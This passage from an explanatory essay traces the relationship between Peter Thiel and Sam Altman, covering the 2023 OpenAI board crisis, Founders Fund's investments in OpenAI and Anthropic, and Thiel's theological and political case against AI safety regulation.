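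Mowshowitz also suggests that fears like Thiel's helped cause the crisis. He argues that stories about effective altruists plotting against OpenAI made Altman and his allies paranoid, and that this led Altman to mislead the board and try to force Toner out. The Slack discussion gives this some support because it shows that OpenAI's leaders saw ties to EA as a problem. Sutskever was in that channel, but the discussion probably didn't turn him against Altman, since he testified that he had already been considering Altman's removal for a year.

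The dates make it harder to blame Thiel. Altman began trying to remove Toner in October, before the November dinner, so only an earlier warning could have influenced him. He also had his own reason to want her gone, since she had just published a paper that praised a competitor at OpenAI's expense. If Hagey's account is right, Altman was still dismissing Thiel's warnings in November, days before the board fired him.

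## How have Thiel and Altman stood since the board crisis?

When Thiel warned Altman about his staff in November 2023, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, already owned a small stake in OpenAI. It had agreed that January to buy shares from existing holders at a $29 billion valuation, according to The Information's *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation* identified five other buyers from documents but relied on an unnamed source for Founders Fund's involvement. The venture firms together paid just over $300 million, so Founders Fund must have paid much less than that.

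None of that money went to OpenAI, because the sellers kept it, and the purchase had nothing to do with the founding pledge.

### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2023 OpenAI arranged another share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, which the board crisis nearly derailed. Founders Fund did not take part. The Information attributed the caution of investors who stayed out to high prices and the threat from Google and Amazon. Founders Fund was also avoiding most generative AI companies at the time, so its decision may not have been a response to Thiel's own warning.

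Founders Fund invested again when the price was much higher. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had been in talks to join a $40 billion round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and in August Fortune listed it among the participants in OpenAI's latest funding. Neither report gives the amount it invested. In August 2026 Fore put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, about 29 times what it was when Founders Fund first invested. The gain per share is smaller because OpenAI has issued many new shares since then.

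In February 2026 Founders Fund also backed Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and named Founders Fund as one of five firms that co-led the round behind its two main investors. The announcement doesn't list how much each investor put in. Temkin (2026), in *Founders Fund nears $6B close for latest growth fund, sources say*, counted Founders Fund among the few firms with significant stakes in both companies.

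This is an odd investment for a firm that Thiel co-founded. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Thiel had told Altman that people much like them would destroy OpenAI. By February 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion, after growing more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Its success shows that people with such beliefs can build a very valuable company, but it doesn't refute Thiel's prediction, which was about OpenAI, where safety advocates were one faction among several.

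However, Thiel may not have chosen the investment. He has his own money in Founders Fund, but most of the money it invests belongs to other people. When it raised a $6 billion fund in spring 2026, outside investors supplied $4.5 billion and the firm's managers and employees, including Thiel, supplied the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026). The firm has to earn those outsiders a return, whatever Thiel thinks of a founder's philosophy. None of the reports on the OpenAI and Anthropic deals says whether he argued for or against them.

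His own opinion of Anthropic seems to be low. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, less than five months after the investment, he reportedly called it a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race" and could "rig the elections in 2028". The quotations come from an article on a partisan website, *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig* (Kew, 2026). A blog post by developia, *Peter Thiel Called the Pope a Communist. He Also Came for Anthropic*, also mentions the election remark and adds that the audience laughed, so he may have been half joking. If he meant it, his complaint had almost reversed since 2023, when he expected AI safety believers to ruin the leading AI company. By 2026 he was worried that a company they had founded was beating everyone else.

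### What they say about each other

Altman has spoken warmly of Thiel since the crisis. In July 2025, when Palantir was facing criticism over its use of data, he rejected the press's picture of Thiel as a "dark lord", called him "one of the most brilliant people" he knew and attributed his more controversial statements to unconventional thinking. This account comes from Xony's *Peter Thiel on Sam Altman*, a machine-written summary, so the wording may not be exact. Altman may have made the remarks in his podcast interview with the comedian Theo Von, *#599* (2025), released on 23 July.

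Politics strained Thiel's position at Y Combinator, but it probably divides him and Altman less now. Altman loudly opposed Trump in 2016, but Von recalled seeing him at Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Many technology executives attended, and going doesn't make anyone a supporter, but it is hard to imagine Altman going to the first inauguration.

A year after the "dark lord" remark, Altman again named Thiel as one of the two people who had taught him to invest. In the podcast that Fore reported on, Altman said an investor could "do okay" by getting into a trend a little early, but to do spectacularly well, "You cannot be following the new wave." By then Thiel's firm was following the AI wave, having bought into the two best-known AI start-ups at valuations in the hundreds of billions.

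Thiel has said much less about Altman on the record. The main example is his "messiah figure" comment to Hagey, which isn't necessarily a compliment, since Thiel gives lectures about false messiahs. He came close to discussing OpenAI on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, when he compared two imaginary AI companies, one that is ethical and restrained and one that makes the same promises but "cuts corners". He found the second more plausible. He didn't name a company and was partly voicing the effective altruists' argument, but OpenAI's former directors had made much the same complaint about Altman.

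### Thiel's case against AI safety

The Rogan interview also contains Thiel's argument before he gave it a religious form. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, reproduces the passage. Thiel accepted much of his opponents' case. He said the companies' cheerful story about AI would probably turn out to be "corporate propaganda", and that if the best they could offer was a future in which people went to the glue factory like old horses, he would want to become a Luddite too.

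People who fear AI want governments to regulate it everywhere at once. Thiel rejected that remedy and gave the example of "global compute governance", meaning worldwide control of the computing power needed to build advanced AI. He said that it "sounds even worse" than the danger from AI.

He drew a parallel with nuclear power. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed how easily a country could get from a civilian reactor to a bomb. Governments could then have allowed some countries to build reactors and forbidden others, which was hard to justify, or set up a world authority to police them all. According to Thiel, they instead regulated nuclear power so heavily that new plants became too expensive to build. One reader of the LessWrong post disputed this, replying that power reactors are close to weapons technology partly because regulators blocked better designs.

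Thiel then conceded that if nuclear technology and hypersonic weapons had kept improving at the old pace, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here and the whole world would be blown up". He thinks the slowdown also did great harm to society. But if slowing one dangerous technology may have saved the world, someone who fears AI can reasonably ask why slowing another would be so much worse.

Thiel also told Rogan that he disliked effective altruists but that "this time around they are winning the arguments", and he predicted that governments would outlaw AI or regulate it to a standstill. The LessWrong post welcomed the remark about winning arguments, which was how its author hoped to change the world. It also expressed respect for Thiel for making a serious case against racing China to build AI, even though he had money in the industry. The post calls him "a founding investor in OpenAI", which repeats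 the usual confusion about 2015. Thiel had suggested that the Chinese Communist Party might restrain AI on its own because it is fanatical about control and AI could weaken its grip, though he said he was not at all sure of this.

In 2024 Thiel thought it possible that China wasn't even a contender in AI. He sounded less doubtful about China two years later at Aspen, where he accused Pope Leo XIV of unwittingly serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, according to Walters (2026) in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. That accusation makes sense only if China would gain from American restraint.

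Since September 2025 Thiel has presented the argument as theology, in lectures in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a false saviour who deceives the world before its end. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. Thiel's Antichrist is a kindly administrator who talks about safety and uses climate change, nuclear war and AI to justify a world government. He casts AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky as "legionnaires" who mean no harm but help to build the treaties and regulators that a tyrant would need. In the 2025 lectures he also applied the idea to tax treaties, sanctions and controls on payments, according to Particle.news' *Leaked Recordings Show Peter Thiel Cast AI Critics and Greta Thunberg*.

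Thiel's argument can be made without the theology. Tyrants often gain power by promising to protect people from something worse, so it is sensible to be suspicious of anyone who demands sweeping authority to deal with a threat that may be exaggerated. Stopping growth is also dangerous, because people who can't all become richer will fight over what there is. Thiel sees AI as almost the only field still moving quickly, so he would rather accept some risk from it than give a world regulator the power to halt it.

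An effective altruist could agree with nearly all of this and still want to slow AI down, because the conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. Thiel has guessed that AI will matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, and it would be absurd to create a world authority to protect against something like that. If AI could kill everyone, the case for one would be much stronger. Effective altruists can also challenge his use of "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians that he takes as the Antichrist's slogan. The verse is usually read as describing people who feel secure just before disaster strikes, a description that fits those who warn of an AI catastrophe least of all.

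Lichtenberg's more personal objection is that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. The stakes Thiel's firm holds in OpenAI and Anthropic give the objection some force. But he has argued against regulators for about 30 years, and his firm was avoiding most AI companies not long before he spoke to Rogan. His financial interests may have made the argument more attractive to him, but they probably didn't produce it.

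In *Peter Thiel* (2026), a September interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, Thiel said he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation, and that people were now debating whether AI was advancing too quickly. In 2024, by contrast, he had predicted that governments would outlaw AI. His change of mind about stagnation makes the case for speed less urgent, though his fear of a world government doesn't depend on that premise.

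Thiel is still critical of effective altruists. In Nashville that autumn, he told an audience that effective altruist ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". The quotation comes from *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which draws on recordings obtained by Politico. It closely resembles Hagey's account of his 2023 warning that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of Altman's staff. Her book was already out, so the recording can't prove what Thiel said at dinner, but it does show that he holds the opinion she attributed to him. He had once been on friendlier terms with the movement, and spoke at its first summit in 2013.

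### Altman and the call to slow down

Altman has meanwhile moved closer to the people Thiel attacks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up with what their models can do. Tuddenham reports that Altman publicly backed the call, as did Musk, whose lawsuit against Altman had failed four months earlier.

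This fits the fears that Altman expressed in his 2015 blog posts. He also expects much more from AI than Thiel does. He told Von in 2025 that his baby son "will never ever be smarter than an AI", and that it probably wouldn't be long before an AI could do Altman's own job. Someone who believes that has more reason to want time for safety work than someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did. But endorsing an essay doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing anything.

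Amodei's proposal is also milder than the world government that Thiel fears, since it relies on companies to restrain themselves. Thiel might not accept the distinction. According to Lichtenberg, he thinks coordinated pauses in AI development would help a future tyrant. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would come close to such a pause, so by Thiel's logic Altman is at risk of becoming a legionnaire.

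Thiel doesn't seem to have called Altman one, and Altman doesn't seem to have answered Thiel's argument either. Thiel had an obvious opportunity, because the Nashville lectures began about two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. In the remarks Tuddenham quotes, he criticized Barack Obama and the pope for exploiting public fear of AI and did not mention Altman. Politico's recordings cover only two of the four evenings, so Thiel may have discussed Altman on one of the others. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, reported on the end of the series and complained that Thiel had talked for about six hours in all and never delivered.
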